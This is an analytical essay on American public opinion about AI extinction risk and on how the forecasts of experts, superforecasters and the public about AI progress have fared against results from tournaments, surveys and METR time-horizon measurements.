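American evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI hold different views. People who say they know a great deal about AI worry more about extinction than others do, and people who scored well on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can do also worried more. Working in the technology industry seems to make no difference. In early 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in it were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Computing graduates in the 2018 survey likewise gave dates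 close to the general public's and far from the researchers'.

Before the event at Harvard, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who had barely heard of them. If knowledge drew people towards the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5%, the well-informed attendees should have given lower estimates than the others. But attendees chose to come, and well-informed people who think the danger is small may have stayed at home.

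### How far the evidence supports each explanation

There is little evidence that the public follows the typical expert. Americans' worry about extinction fell after April 2023 and rose again in 2025, with no known matching change in researchers' risk estimates. When LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, the expectations of its public panel hardly changed.

This doesn't show that people ignore experts, since most of the public has probably never heard what the typical expert thinks. People may be willing to follow experts but have heard only the outspoken ones.

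The news explanation fits the evidence better, though some of its predictions fail. Fear of extinction did fade after the open letters of 2023, but general unease about AI did not. Based on the fieldwork dates in Pew Research Center (2026), unease jumped between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the start of August 2023. The increase has lasted three years, so it doesn't look like a reaction to a few warnings, unless worrying stories kept appearing.

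Having heard a lot about AI also made little difference to how worried people were in Monmouth's 2023 poll, though a larger difference would be expected if the public followed the news. In the Harvard results, people did become more worried after hearing an argument, but they were an unusual audience and heard it at unusual length.

Direct experience may influence the public more than experts or the news do. According to The Argument, an American magazine, voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. One of the magazine's guests worried that only a crisis would make AI a major issue for the public. In the same discussion, AI was compared with abortion, where polls failed to show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. If that is right, people will respond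 more to lost jobs and hacked hospitals than to forecasts.

Neither explanation has been properly tested on timing, because almost all of this evidence concerns how worried people are. The main exception is the Swedish correlations, which are close to zero.

### Interviewing the same people again

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Asking them the same questions about AI again would show who had changed their minds since the summer, and whether they were the ones who had followed the September warnings.

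Returning to the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. The margin of error in the summer survey was about 3.5 points. If two surveys of that size question different people, the margin on the change between them is about 4.9 points. If they question the same people, it is roughly:

3.5 × √[2 × (1 − r)]

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If *r* is 0.7, the margin falls to about 2.7 points, so researchers could detect a rise of three or four points that they would miss with separate polls.

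A panel alone couldn't separate the effect of Hubinger's warning from that of the hacking stories, because both came out in the same weeks. To separate them, researchers would need to randomly assign what people read. One group could read a warning like Hubinger's, another the median estimates from LEAP's experts, a third both, and a fourth an unrelated article. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036, 2050 and 2100.

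The group that read both would be the most informative. People in it who follow expert opinion would probably treat Hubinger as one expert among hundreds and answer near the expert median. Those who follow striking news would probably be about as worried as people who read only the warning.

People who have just read "5%" may answer "5%" without believing it, so the researchers should also ask about something the texts didn't mention, such as the year HLMI will arrive. They should repeat all the questions after one month and after six months. They should also record which news stories people open, because someone already frightened of AI may remember reading more frightening stories than they did.

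## Whose forecasts have been closer so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, but the same groups also forecast AI progress, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Experts have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, and all groups have mostly underestimated it. The public has the weakest record overall, although the date it gave in 2018 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) now looks better than the researchers' date.

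### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were known. These questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts who answered questions in their own field. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

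The college graduates did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, similar to the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This score combines all topics, so it doesn't show how well the graduates forecast AI. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and the graduates' trouble with small probabilities may explain part of their low score.

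Experts and superforecasters made very different forecasts about AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
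| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, superforecasters more so. One way to compare them is to divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiply the results:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

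The four outcomes weren't independent, because they all resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

Experts' better results on AI could come from a general optimism about technology as much as from knowledge of AI. They also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

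Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend method.

### Accurate forecasters don't share a view of the risk

Since superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, one might conclude that they also underestimated the danger. That depends on how closely a forecaster connects the two. Suppose one superforecaster in 2022 gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 4% if progress was rapid and 0.5% otherwise. The overall estimate would be:

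0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.85%

This person should raise the estimate to 4% after learning that progress is rapid. A colleague who made the same mistake about progress, but who thinks the risk is 0.1% at any speed, has no reason to change that estimate.

The tournament's organisers checked whether participants who had been more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test is limited because few of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with skill at judging the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet.

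A second group of forecasters produced a similar result on questions only about AI. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, forecast the year's AI developments. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the results. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the year's developments about as accurately as those who expected it later.

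That survey also included some of the few resolved questions about danger. OpenAI rates its own models' potential for serious harm, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The rise in the weapons rating suggests that people who worry about AI don't always overestimate it, though a company's rating of what a model could do is very different from a disaster.

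### A Millennium Prize problem within a year

The LEAP survey allows a comparison that includes the public. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

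The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers, so all three groups put the chance by 2030 at around one in five.

It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI, followed in November.

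If the experts' 10% for 2027 is spread evenly over the months it covers, it implies only about a 4% chance of a solution in the first year. One surprise of this size doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, but it was in the same direction as the four in the tournament.

In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or 18 months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists who gave high probabilities, and so came closest, often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The timing was nearly right, although a different company published first. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less, so the experts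 disagreed with one another far more than the typical expert disagreed with the public.

LEAP may still have to wait to score the question. Its rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute to report a solution, and a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and took more than seven years in the one case so far. Some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of these delays. They may turn out to be right about the delays, even though AI solved the problems much sooner than most of them expected.

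### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast the longest software task, by METR's measure, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The table shows these forecasts beside earlier ones about the FrontierMath problems.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
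| Longest task at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. AI had already passed the public's forecast for the year, with almost eight months of the year left.

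METR has since published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra probably succeeds half the time on week-long tasks, since that is the success rate METR usually uses for its headline measure, so the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability would be shorter.

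A rough estimate is still possible. METR has found that the two measures grow at very similar rates. If the 80% figure has doubled every 3.6 months since May, then at the end of December, about 7.8 months later, it would be:

3.1 × 2^(7.8 / 3.6) ≈ 14 hours

That is about four times what any of the three groups forecast. The public and the superforecasters differed by half an hour, which is small compared with their errors of more than ten hours. On the same assumption, AI would have reached eight hours in early October, before even the superforecasters' date of 2028.

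Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A doubling in hours therefore doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, and a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI had already passed this easy stretch before LEAP asked its question, so the difference in difficulty can't explain why the forecasts were too low. Measurement error is a bigger concern, because METR warned in May that its results above 16 hours were unreliable and has since changed its set of tasks.

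The public was also further off on FrontierMath, if the 40.7% score reported by Epoch AI covers the same three difficulty levels as LEAP's question. The typical expert saw a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result fell just inside the range experts expected. The typical member of the public saw the same chance of a score above 35%. The score at the end of 2025 was even higher than the 38% the public forecast for the end of 2027.

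### The public's 2026 against the researchers' 2061

So far, the public has expected progress no sooner than experts have, except in 2018. That year, the public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2026, while the researchers' forecast gave the same chance by 2061.

By late 2026, HLMI has not arrived, even by the public survey's weaker definition, which requires machines to outperform the median person at nearly all economically relevant tasks. AI is far better than the median person at programming and mathematics. But people also earn their living by cleaning, cooking, building and caring for patients, and machines are still worse than the median person at much of this work.

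METR's figures don't measure that kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why even an eight-hour result wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well. And most jobs involve dealing with people and producing results that a program can't mark as right or wrong.

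AI also remains weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. For the 2018 definition, these weaknesses are a smaller obstacle than physical work, because the median person can't design a useful test of AI or do OpenAI's research either.

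The public's date was too early, but it will still have been closer than 2061 if machines meet the weaker definition before the middle of 2043, the midpoint between the two. That seems more likely than not given how quickly AI has taken over tasks on computers, though it depends on robots improving much faster than they have so far.

The researchers had answered a harder question and could still be right about it. But by 2023 they had moved their forecast from 2061 to 2047.

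### Why the nearer date doesn't show skill

The public forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026 and the same chance that it would come later, so the outcome so far neither confirms nor refutes their forecast. The survey asked about 2028, 2038 and 2068, all of which are still in the future.

The number itself may also mean little, because someone with no idea can answer "50%" and score well by luck. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. On the question about Olympiad gold, superforecasters, at 2.3%, would score 0.95, and experts, at 8.6%, would score 0.84. Someone who guessed 50% would beat both with a score of 0.25. On questions about nuclear attacks that never happened, the same person would again score 0.25, far worse than the 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%.

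A group that expects everything soon will be right about whatever does come soon. Suppose that in 2018 Marta, the shop manager, gave ten years each to HLMI, commercial fusion power and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If only HLMI arrives near her date, she will look like a gifted forecaster to readers who see only her AI forecast, even though she was wrong about the other two. The American public gave another early date in 2023, when its median answer put AGI two years away.

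Skilled forecasters should also do well on more than one question. The public's forecasts were too early in 2018 and too late on FrontierMath in 2025, and in 2026 the public gave the latest date of any group for eight-hour software tasks. Different people answered these surveys, but nothing in their answers suggests that ordinary Americans had a good understanding of AI progress that experts lacked.

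### Which forecasts to trust for which questions

The current trend is the best starting point for predicting AI's test scores over the next year or two, and the median forecast of many experts is the next best. Where the public and experts differed, the public's median has been less accurate. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved forecasts. It found that crowds of forecasters generally predicted the right rate of events but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Forecasters appear to have consistently underestimated AI progress, so it makes sense to expect somewhat more progress than the median expert does.

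Knowing about this bias doesn't make it easy to correct. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 AI Digest forecasters, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the forecast in case progress was speeding up. Less than two months later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too low.

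Forecasts of what AI does outside tests deserve less trust than forecasts of test scores, whoever makes them. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about the FrontierMath test, with a median forecast of 40%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

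Tests can also make AI look more useful than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. If Naam's comparison is fair, the public's slow forecasts might be more accurate about AI's practical effects than about its test scores.

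The tournament gives no reason to trust experts over superforecasters on rare events over a few years, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, but it gives good reason to trust either group over the graduates. For an AI catastrophe this century, past accuracy doesn't justify trusting one group over another or favoring a high estimate over a low one, so readers have to judge the arguments.

### What the results in 2030 could settle

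If no AI catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, that will reveal almost nothing about who was right. Suppose a worried expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance by then and a sceptic gives it 0.1%, and a reader finds them equally believable. After a safe 2030, the reader's confidence in the sceptic should be:

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.900) ≈ 53%

It would have risen by only three percentage points, and most experts gave probabilities far below 10%, which would make the change smaller still.

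Questions will be more useful when the groups disagree and the answers aren't nearly certain. The tournament's experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the superforecasters will have missed badly again, on a question much closer to the dispute about risk than a test score is.

LEAP's panel will vote in December 2030 on the speed of AI progress. Unusually, the public expected the most votes for "rapid", with an average forecast of 26% of the panel, compared with 23% among experts and 14% among superforecasters. If a large share of the panel chooses "rapid", the public's forecast will be the closest, but being three points closer than the experts would again be little evidence of skill.

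Experts might be too optimistic in their forecasts about the physical world, as they were about climate technology. Driverless taxis will be one test of this. Driverless cars provided about 0.3% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For 2030, experts forecast 20%, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%.

The LEAP question about an AI disaster that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is the closest to a question about catastrophe. The experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031. If one happens by then, it will count in favour of the experts and superforecasters, who both thought it much more likely by 2050 than the public did. Otherwise, we will learn little about whose forecasts are closer, because even the experts and superforecasters thought it probably wouldn't happen that soon.

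The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to find the panellists who did best on questions such as AI's programming scores in 2030 and see what they think about other topics, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By then, the tournament's forecasts will be eight years old, long enough to show whether people who are good at forecasting that far ahead tend to see more danger or less. In its study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the institute had the concerned group and the sceptics search for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Those answers will be more useful than another set of test scores, because both sides said in advance what they would learn from them.
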